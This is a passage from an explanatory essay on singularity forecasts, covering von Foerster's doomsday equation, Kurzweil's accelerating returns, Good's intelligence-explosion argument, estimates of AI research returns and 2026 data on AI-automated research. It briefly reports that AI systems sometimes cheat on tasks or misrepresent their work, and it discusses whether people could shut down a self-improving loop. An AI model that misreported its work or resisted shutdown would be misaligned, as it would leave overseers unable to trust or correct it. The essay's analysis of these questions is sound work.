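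Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The formula fits two millennia of population data but can give absurd results outside that period. When they ran it backwards for fun, it gave a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before anyone thought the universe began.

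| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Annual growth by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 billion | about 3 billion | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | 14% |

The formula gives about 62 trillion people on the day before the singularity. Spread over all the land on Earth, they would have about two square metres each. The paper's joke was that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death".

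### How the population left the curve

Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* to call the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and von Foerster and his students vigorously defended it. The economist Javier Birchenall revisited the episode in *Science* in October 2026 and found that hyperbolic growth consistently beat conventional projections, which repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026).

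The historian Alan MacEachern dates the formula's failure to about 1993, when the population began to fall behind it. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead in 1994. The difference hardly matters, because the two lines were crossing around then, and the formula gives 5.64 billion for the start of 1994, very close to the actual number.

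The process that would have carried the population to infinity had broken down much earlier. Annual growth peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula requires only about 1.6% for that year, so the population was growing faster than predicted just as its growth rate began to fall. Under the formula, the rate should have climbed to 2.1% by 1980 and 2.9% by 1993. It fell instead, but the extra growth in the 1960s kept the total above the curve for years. Judged by totals alone, the formula would have seemed to hold three decades after growth had stopped accelerating. The growth rate is the better test because hyperbolic growth is defined by how that rate changes.

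Fertility fell as contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took paid work, and more families moved to cities. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation does leave this out, but the criticism is unfair to the paper, which ends by urging people to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his students wanted a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, and said that keeping the population steady would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The population is still growing, partly because people live longer and partly because earlier growth left so many people of childbearing age.

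Von Foerster may not have believed in his doomsday. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with him, calls it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. In Rocha's account, von Foerster meant it to show that a model that never changes is hopeless, and to encourage people to limit their numbers before the planet did so for them. Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never admitted to a trick. MacEachern went through his papers in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* and found that von Foerster once wrote a withering reply to a letter about the article, then had to revise the reply in a hurry because the letter was a joke.

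### When the date arrived

*Newsweek* published Gibbs's article on 13 November 2026, the predicted day, when the population was a little over eight billion. In it, Cohen pointed out that the precise day was a birthday joke and that the margin of error was five and a half years. Taken literally, that margin extends to 2032, but the formula is already far off, because moving the singularity to 2032 and leaving the rest unchanged would still require about 33 billion people today.

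Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where they debated whether warnings of catastrophe help to prevent it, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong* (2026). Warnings about the ozone layer did help, because governments acted on them. It is much less clear that the doomsday equation helped, since most of the reasons for falling fertility concern individual families, and few parents are likely to have read *Science*.

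Birchenall thinks von Foerster's mathematics was sound but that he wrongly treated the conditions of his own time as permanent. Someone in 200 BC who extrapolated from the growth that followed the invention of farming would have expected today's population by the year 1000. According to Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione*, Birchenall urges the same caution about AI, whose current progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to ever faster growth. He is right that a curve's fit to past data is not enough to show that growth will keep accelerating. That would take evidence that whatever drives the acceleration will continue. For population, the driver was parents' willingness to keep having large families.

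### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out a broader theory of why progress accelerates in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, and developed it in *The Singularity Is Near*. In his account, biological and technological evolution both use the products of one stage to create the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Capability therefore grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more useful, it also attracts more money and people, so the exponential growth rate itself rises.

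Kurzweil's main evidence is computing. He calculated that the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. Five kinds of hardware produced this trend in turn: electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last. Kurzweil reads the shrinking doubling times as double exponential growth, which remains finite. However, three doubling times are too few to rule out hyperbolic growth.

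He also estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached at its end, so that the first contributes 20 years, the second 40, and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is nearer 15,000. This difference matters less than the difficulty of defining a year of progress.

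He based his date of 2045 on the growth curve for computing. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, so ten billion brains would have 10^26. He expected a thousand dollars to buy that much computing by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computers, each year's new machines would have about a billion times the capacity of all human brains today. He thought a change that large would deserve the name Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept the date, along with his forecast of human-level AI by 2029, and predicted that by 2045 people will have expanded their intelligence a millionfold by merging with machines.

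Kurzweil's date of 2045 is when an estimated curve crosses a threshold he chose, and nothing becomes infinite then. The date depends on the estimate of the brain's computing power, and Kendiukhov cites estimates from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 operations per second, with a median of 10^19. If computing power per dollar doubles every year, using the median instead of Kurzweil's figure delays the threshold by ten years, and using the highest estimate delays it by thirty. These delays are fairly small given how widely the estimates differ, but only if the doubling continues at that pace. With a doubling every two years, they would be twenty and sixty years. The date also depends on the assumption that more computing power means more intelligence. Walsh rejects this assumption, adapting an idea from Vinge to argue that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess.

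### The knee of the curve

Kurzweil often says the world is approaching the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth that nobody noticed becomes explosive. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, objected that an exponential curve has no knee.

If a quantity doubles every year, an ordinary chart of it over twenty years looks flat until about year 15 and then seems to take off, because at year 15 the quantity is still only about 3% of its final height. A chart of just the first ten years, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, looks flat until about year 5 and then seems to take off. The growth rate is the same throughout, and the position of the bend depends on where the chart ends. An observer at any date who plots the past this way will therefore see growth that seems to explode in the last few years.

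Kurzweil describes the knee as the stage at which the trend becomes noticeable, and in that sense there can be one. A doubling from one to two units of computing power may change nothing, while a later doubling makes some useful program possible for the first time. But then the important date depends on what the program needs, and an argument for it has to say why that threshold matters. The shape of the curve cannot supply the answer. (A hyperbolic curve is different, since T is a special date on any chart.)

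### A chart that always points to the present

Kurzweil's other famous exhibit, a chart called "Countdown to Singularity", plots milestones from the beginnings of life through the first mammals, the first humans, farming and printing to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps between events shrinking from billions of years to a decade or so.

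Sandberg's complaints of cherry-picking and of better memory for recent events apply here because Kurzweil chose the milestones. Kurzweil replied with a second chart, which combined fifteen lists from sources such as *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The events on those lists fell around much the same line. That answers the charge of cherry-picking but doesn't deal with the bias in memory, because the people who made the lists all lived at about the same time and knew more about the twentieth century than the tenth.

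Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006). He argued that a chart with "time before present" on its axis points to the present no matter when someone draws it. A chronicler in any century could list one important event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, which make a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Chroniclers in the years 1000 and 1800 would get the same line, and each could conclude that history was reaching a critical point in his own lifetime.

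The mathematics supports Kelly. If the gap between events is proportional to the time before the present, then the frequency of events is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the date of an event and T is the date of the chart. This curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on whatever date the chart is drawn. Kurzweil's law describes exponential growth instead, and the hyperbola doesn't support his date of 2045. Kurzweil replied that his metaphor refers to the event horizon of a black hole, not to a point of infinity. This clarifies what he means by "singularity" but doesn't fix the chart. His computing data are much stronger evidence because they use calendar dates and a quantity that engineers can measure.

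### S-curves and the next technology

Modis had another objection, which matters more for forecasts. Growth in nature usually follows an S-curve, which looks exponential in its early part. In the logistic equation dx/dt = k x (1 − x/M), M is the maximum. When x is 1% of M, its growth rate is only 1% below the exponential rate, which is too small a difference to detect in rough data. By the time x reaches half of M, the growth rate has halved, and from then on x increases by less each year. Modis had compiled the lists of milestones that Kurzweil used. He fitted a logistic curve to them and concluded that the rate of change was near its peak around the end of the twentieth century and would then decline.

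Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that a new one takes over as the old one flattens, partly because engineers look harder for alternatives when progress slows. In his view, these successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. He accepts that physics will eventually limit this growth but thinks the limit is very far off.

Computing does fit this description, with four handovers in a century. But it is a single case, and Kurzweil had reason to notice it because it had gone so well. Airliner speeds also followed an S-curve. Jets replaced propellers, and passengers now cross the Atlantic at about the same speed as in the 1960s. Supersonic aircraft were the next technology, but Concorde, which stayed in service the longest, made its final flight in 2003. We can't predict from the theory of successive S-curves whether a field will develop like computing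 or like airliners. We have to examine the particular technology that would take over and whether it works.

### Milestones that converge on the 2020s

Some later writers accept that world history has been hyperbolic and draw a very different conclusion from Kurzweil's. Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist, listed about twenty turning points from the origin of life to the late twentieth century and found that each phase was roughly 2.7 times shorter than the one before. If that continued, infinitely many phases would fit into a finite time. For example, a phase of 100 years would be followed by phases of 37, 14 and 5 years, and the whole series would end after about 159 years. Panov's series converged early in the twenty-first century.

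In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Andrey Korotayev, a Russian historian and anthropologist, fitted hyperbolas to Panov's list and the one that Modis and Kurzweil had used, and got singularities in 2027 and 2029 respectively. He doesn't expect progress to become infinite in either year, perhaps because he had earlier studied hyperbolic population growth, which he and others found had ended around 1970. He interprets the singularity as the point by which the old pattern of acceleration must end, and he expects change to slow down afterwards.

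Korotayev's method avoids part of Kelly's objection, because he fitted T to the data instead of setting it to the date of the chart. But the agreement between 2027 and 2029 is less impressive than it looks, because both lists end in the 1990s and a hyperbola has to reach infinity after its last event. When the gaps between the last events are only decades long, the fitted date is bound to come soon afterwards. The lists also overlap, since any short history of the world will include the origin of life, farming and the industrial revolution. Panov's and Korotayev's turning points also have no agreed unit, so whatever happens in 2027 or 2029, it will be hard to tell whether important events have become more or less frequent.

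### Whether runaway growth could be undone

If a growth formula gives an infinite value at some date, that shows only that the formula must fail before then. It doesn't show what pattern of growth will come next or whether people could return to the old one.

The equation for hyperbolic growth doesn't make reversal any harder than prevention. Unlike the earlier equation for a tipping point, it has no second resting state to hold the system in place. If people reduce k to 0, x stops growing at once, and if k becomes negative, x starts to fall. A society might well have both hyperbolic growth and a tipping point, but the tipping point would need separate evidence.

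Population growth stopped accelerating sixty years before the predicted singularity, and no government had to take control of it. The growth that had already happened is harder to reverse. The United Nations expects the population to reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and returning to the 3 billion of 1960 by having fewer children would take many generations. That reversal would be difficult because of how long people live and how many of them there are. It would be just as difficult if the population had reached eight billion by steady exponential growth.

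Hyperbolic growth could contribute to a loss of control if people react slowly. If a society needs five years to respond, exponential growth of 3% a year raises x by about 16% during any such delay. In the hyperbolic case with e = 1, the same delay is harmless at first, but once x passes about 6.7 the singularity is less than five years away, so a society that waits for alarming figures will respond too late. This is a good reason to watch growth rates, but a real curve will depart from the formula before T, and if it does so early enough, there is no deadline for responding.

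Kurzweil's milestones record only when each thing first appeared, so they cannot show later losses. A chart of this kind includes the invention of writing but omits the four centuries when mainland Greece had no writing. His claim that the Singularity will transform human life irreversibly therefore needs evidence other than his curves. He expects people to merge with their machines, so the relevant evidence would be about whether those people could later separate from them.

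## The intelligence explosion

Von Foerster's formula did not predict that population growth would slow, because it described how fast the population grew but not the decisions behind the growth. The argument for an intelligence explosion instead starts from a cause, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. Whether this loop would speed up or fade depends on quantities that researchers can so far estimate only roughly.

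### Good's argument and its proviso

Good made his argument in three sentences, which contain four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

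The first step is a definition, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The third is nearly as safe, because if the ultraintelligent machine is the best that people can design, a better designer should be able to improve on it. This step would fail only if people had already come close to the best possible design, or if the machine were a better designer only in that it worked faster.

Most of the later debate concerns the fourth step. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues that it might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last or may require something that machines can't supply by thinking, such as more chips. Good's steps also don't specify how long each improvement takes. If each new machine took ten times as long to design as the one before, all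 the machines he describes would eventually exist, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often drop the proviso. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), for example, ends its quotation just before it. But the four steps concern only what machines could design, and whether they would be docile enough for people to rely on is a separate question. The proviso is also slightly circular, because people who need a machine's advice on how to control it must already have enough control to get honest advice.

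### From AI to AI++

Chalmers reworked the argument in 2010 so that readers could examine each step separately. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will lead to AI+ soon after, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" within decades. Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities to build more intelligent ones, such as disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate prevention.

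The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. If they use a method they can keep improving, such as programming or machine learning, further improvements should take them past the human level. Not every method can be improved this way. Parents create human-level intelligence, for example, but having more children does not show anyone how to create superhuman intelligence.

Chalmers's argument for the step from AI+ to AI++ depends on the premise that a gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than its designers, then after 25 generations the machines are about eleven times as intelligent as the first, and enough generations will exceed any level. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the machines improve forever but never become more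 than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers doubts that returns would diminish like this. He argues that Alan Turing was perhaps only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. This is a good reason to think small gains can matter a great deal at the human level. It is weaker evidence about later generations, because Turing's ability was so valuable when there were important designs that nobody had found yet.

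### Explosion or fizzle

Proportional gains would make the machines ever more intelligent, at a speed that depended on how long each gain took. Economists study this with a quantity called the returns to research, or r. For AI, r is the number of times capability doubles when the cumulative research put into it doubles once.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, research effort is proportional to AI capability, and nothing is lost by running research in parallel. If r is 1.5, capability doubles whenever cumulative research grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.5), or about 1.59, so each doubling takes about 1.59 times as much new research as the last. But the AI systems do research twice as fast after each doubling, so the next one takes 1.59/2, or about 0.79, times as long. If r is 0.7, cumulative research must grow by a factor of 2^(1/0.7), or about 2.69, and each doubling takes about 1.35 times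 as long as the last.

| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 8.1 months | 6 months | 4.8 months |
| Third | 10.9 months | 6 months | 3.8 months |
| Fifth | 19.7 months | 6 months | 2.4 months |
| Tenth | 87 months | 6 months | about 3 weeks |
| All ten | about 27 years | 5 years | 26 months |
| Finite-time singularity | none | none | 29 months |

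With r = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to 6/(1 − 0.794), or about 29 months. This is the hyperbolic growth of the previous section, with e equal to 1 − 1/r. With r = 1, growth is exponential. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes longer than the last. Capability still rises a thousandfold in 27 years, which would transform many industries but would not be an explosion.

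Near the threshold, small differences in r greatly change the timing. If the first doubling takes six months, the formula reaches infinity after about eight years when r is 1.1 but in under two years when r is 2.

### How large r is

Twenty-two researchers, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a review of the evidence, on 28 September 2026 (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The review relies mainly on estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% ranges are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, of which only the last rules out a fizzle.

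Other estimates are similar. Davidson and colleagues cite work by Epoch AI, a research institute, that gives values from 0.8 to 3.5 in several areas of AI. They also cite an estimate of 1.2 by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the teams were separate, since Davidson is also one of the 22 authors and Whitfill is one of Cunningham's co-authors. The researchers also work from much the same few years of data.

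Estimates of r based on that history could be too high or too low. Companies used rapidly growing amounts of computing power while improving their software, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from bigger computers. If so, r is lower than it seems. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, which would make r higher. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting the people who published papers, which is a rough guide to how much work companies did in private.

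Chan and colleagues use the averages of these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last, and with a first doubling of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today after about 17 months. However, the averages imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the rate, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If r stays the same but doubling the number of researchers exactly doubles the rate, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, which is still very fast, so the objection affects the date more than the conclusion.

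It is also unclear what is doubling. In most models it is efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power supports. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such a model describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. A company might end up with millions of AI researchers, none better than the best human, which would be an enormous change but not yet AI++. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers could already support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems.

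### Software, chips and factories

A loop that improves only software could run out of improvements. In a paper for the research group Forethought, Davidson and colleagues therefore distinguish three loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and the better chips allow better AI. In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories, and the additional chips help design better robots.

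| Loop | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | About 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | Many months to introduce new chips | About 65% | A further 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | About 80% | A further 10^5 times on Earth |

The last column measures effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for how efficiently software uses it. In recent years, a thousandfold increase has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two early language models from OpenAI. The software loop could produce about four such improvements before reaching its limit.

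The loops would probably begin in the order the table lists them. Software research takes place entirely on computers, and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff do it. Chip designers often learn their skills through apprenticeship, so an AI has less to learn from, and hardware experiments take place in the physical world. Factories require capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

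Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of intelligence explosion by the loops they need: a software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. They put the chance that progress would keep accelerating at about 50%, 75% and 90% respectively, assuming that AI has already automated the work and leaving out regulation and war. The full-stack estimate is high because, if robots can build robots, doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, and any improvement in their design then pushes r above 1. The full-stack explosion would also be the slowest of the three. The software explosion, the sudden kind that Good's readers tend to imagine, is the least likely to keep accelerating.

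### When ideas get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion lack adequate support. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who found that keeping up Moore's law required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the same is true of intelligence, each generation of machines will need far more effort than the last to produce the same improvement.

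The figures are sound, but they don't show that the loop would die out. An 18-fold increase in researchers is a little over four doublings. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times. Each doubling of research effort therefore came with about five doublings of output, which makes r about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Ideas did get harder to find, but if the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, progress would have sped up. Davidson and colleagues report the same figure for hardware, but concede that it would be lower if it counted only intellectual work, because the historical input also includes money spent on equipment.

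A better version of Thorstad's objection is that r may fall. A high average in the past doesn't guarantee a high value for the next doubling, and Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually drop below 1 as software approaches physical limits. The remaining disagreement is about how far progress would go before that happens. Nobody has good evidence about this. Davidson and colleagues estimate 13 orders of magnitude of possible improvement, but not how much of that a given company could achieve.

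Thorstad also argues that enormous growth in computing power has brought only steady improvement in fields such as chess. Ord's reply to claims of this kind is that chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Steady improvement in ratings is therefore not evidence of a slowdown, but Walsh's point that the shape of a curve depends on the scale is a problem for both sides. For AI research, the relevant scale is how much faster the systems make the next improvement.

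### The slowest step

Thorstad's second main reason is bottlenecks. A system improves only as fast as the essential part that is hardest to improve. Suppose a research project takes ten months, and AI does nine months of the work a hundred times faster. The project now takes about 1.1 months, roughly a ninth as long. Making the AI a million times faster would save only a few more days, because it can't speed up the remaining month of work.

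Automating that last month would remove this bottleneck, so the question is which steps would resist automation longest. Chan and colleagues consider three besides tasks that AI can't yet do:

- Computing power: researchers have to test ideas by running experiments. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible. If small experiments are a reliable guide to large models, it may not be. The authors say the evidence doesn't settle which is true.
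- Data: supplies of text from the internet are growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. In biology, nature has to do the checking, which is slow.
- Time: the longest training runs take three months or more. Developers can improve a finished model without a new run, but it is unclear how far that can go.

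Training time matters most to whether capability could reach infinity. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time. Any finite number of trips, each with a finite gain, leaves capability finite, so a finite-time singularity requires infinitely many trips by a certain date, and the generation time has to approach zero. Ord describes a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in which computers design their own replacements. The first doubling of speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed rises sixteenfold a year once doublings reach that limit, but it never becomes infinite.

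The example with r = 1.5 breaks down in a similar way. Its fourth doubling takes three months, about as long as a large training run does now, and ends about 18 months after the start. Growth could keep accelerating after that if each new generation brought several doublings at once, but the finite-time singularity at 29 months would not occur. Ord thinks the most plausible path is that progress speeds up as machines take over from people, then continues exponentially at machine speed, and finally levels off. His argument rules out growth to infinity but not an explosion in the ordinary sense, since the exponential phase could still be very fast.

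Cunningham and colleagues describe a milder failure, which they call a growth spurt. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the cost of training. For a time, the company's figures would look like the start of an intelligence explosion.

### Walsh on the wrong ability and Hutter on the view from inside

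Walsh argues that believers in the singularity confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. A program that translates more accurately than any human can't necessarily write better translation programs. This is a good objection to loose talk of intelligence "improving itself", and it would have been a strong one against the AI of 2016, when translation programs did nothing but translate. It is weaker now that companies train general systems to write code and run AI experiments, because improving AI is one of the tasks those systems do.

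The opposite mismatch may be more likely. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the wider economy. AI might become very good at speeding up its own training, where a computer can score every attempt, but improve slowly at work whose quality is hard to measure. There could then be an explosion in AI research that people outside the field hardly noticed.

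In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. He considered a society of minds running as software on ever-faster hardware. Everything inside would speed up together, including the inhabitants' thoughts and clocks, so life and progress would seem ordinary to them while the outside world seemed to slow down. Outsiders would see more and more activity but would soon be unable to follow it.

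Hutter's argument shows that a gain in speed is not the same as a gain in intelligence, and that whether growth is "explosive" depends on whose clock one uses. It doesn't rule out an explosion. People can measure a doubling in calendar time, however long it feels to the machines. His point about outsiders is more troublesome, because people who can no longer follow the research will have to rely on indirect measures.

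### AI doing AI research in 2026

Some measurements relevant to the debate became available in 2026, mostly from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company announced this figure in September. "Leads" means that Claude completes the work with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that the share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company also said in September that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The two findings are compatible because the work Claude doesn't lead can still limit how fast the research advances.

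Chan and colleagues add that AI wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. They also report that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. They conclude that an explosion is possible, but that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold for one.

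Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate how far away the threshold is. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The index rises by about 6.5 points when AI software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return to research about 1. At that return, the loop can sustain its own acceleration only if a 6.5-point rise also makes research about 2.7 times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

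The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9% per point, well below 15%, and the authors think the fourfold figure is too high. They therefore conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the authors think the return has been rising, so the most recent points may have added more.

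METR, a non-profit that studies the capabilities of AI systems, released newer figures on 5 November 2026. It had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. By that reckoning, Anthropic's progress would have been only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

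Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. That doubling would meet Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% per index point only if the two models were less than about five points apart. Even then, the comparison would be generous, because self-reported gains tend to be too high and making researchers faster doesn't speed up experiments that are waiting for chips.

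METR's estimate has other weaknesses. Diario Popular reports that the benchmarks consist of tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. To allow for such doubts, METR gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

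If the figure is correct, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. This is strong evidence that the loop exists and has begun to matter. An explosion, however, requires the pace to keep rising because of the improvements it produces. People still direct the research, and most of the gain comes from using AI as an assistant. Excellent tools can double a company's speed once without speeding it up further. The next few doublings will be more informative, particularly if they take less time without faster growth in staff or chips.

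*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a theoretical study, finds that a self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplification. Speed alone is therefore a poor test of whether a loop is self-amplifying. The study also finds that rising difficulty can end a period of self-amplification.

### Whether people could stop it

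A research loop that is speeding up can still stop, because it needs chips, electricity and permission to use them. If people withhold any of these, the research ends however high r is. Chalmers counted deliberate prevention among his defeaters. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Those cancellations affected future supplies of computing power, not an explosion in progress, but they show that people outside the industry still have some control over its inputs.

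The three kinds of explosion differ in who could stop them. A full-stack explosion would take years and need mines, factories and power stations on a scale that no government could overlook. An AI-technology explosion would probably depend on companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, so several countries could interrupt it. A software explosion could take place on chips that one company already has. The company's managers could switch it off in an afternoon, but a government might not know it was happening.

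Faster progress would also make delay more harmful. In the example with r = 1.5, a government that takes six months to act misses one doubling if it starts at the beginning and more than three if it starts a year and a half later. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, recommends that governments monitor high-stakes experiments and build the option to shut them down. This means preparing the shutdown option in advance, since officials can't design it during the six months in which they need it.

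Stopping one company may not be enough either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organisations share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even though no single organisation is. A country that halted its own research while its rivals continued would give up its influence over the result. That country would lose control, though humanity as a whole could still stop.

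Stopping the loop also wouldn't restore the earlier state. People could delete a dangerous model, but they would still know that it was possible and roughly how to build it, as they do with nuclear weapons. Whether the change would be hard to reverse depends on what the model had already done and who had copies of it, which r doesn't measure.

Chan and colleagues warn that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". It could close if the machines controlled their own inputs or could prevent people from cutting those inputs off, and a later section examines whether a superintelligence could do that. The case for an intelligence explosion concerns only how quickly the machines would improve, so a separate argument is needed about what they would do. Good also separated the two questions. His four steps lead to the explosion, and whether anyone could still turn back depends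 on his proviso about docility.

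## The economic singularity

An intelligence explosion could take place inside one company's computers while shops, hospitals and building sites carried on much as before. An economic singularity could not, because it concerns total output, which governments measure as gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two forms:

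- In a Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite on every date.
- In a Type II growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

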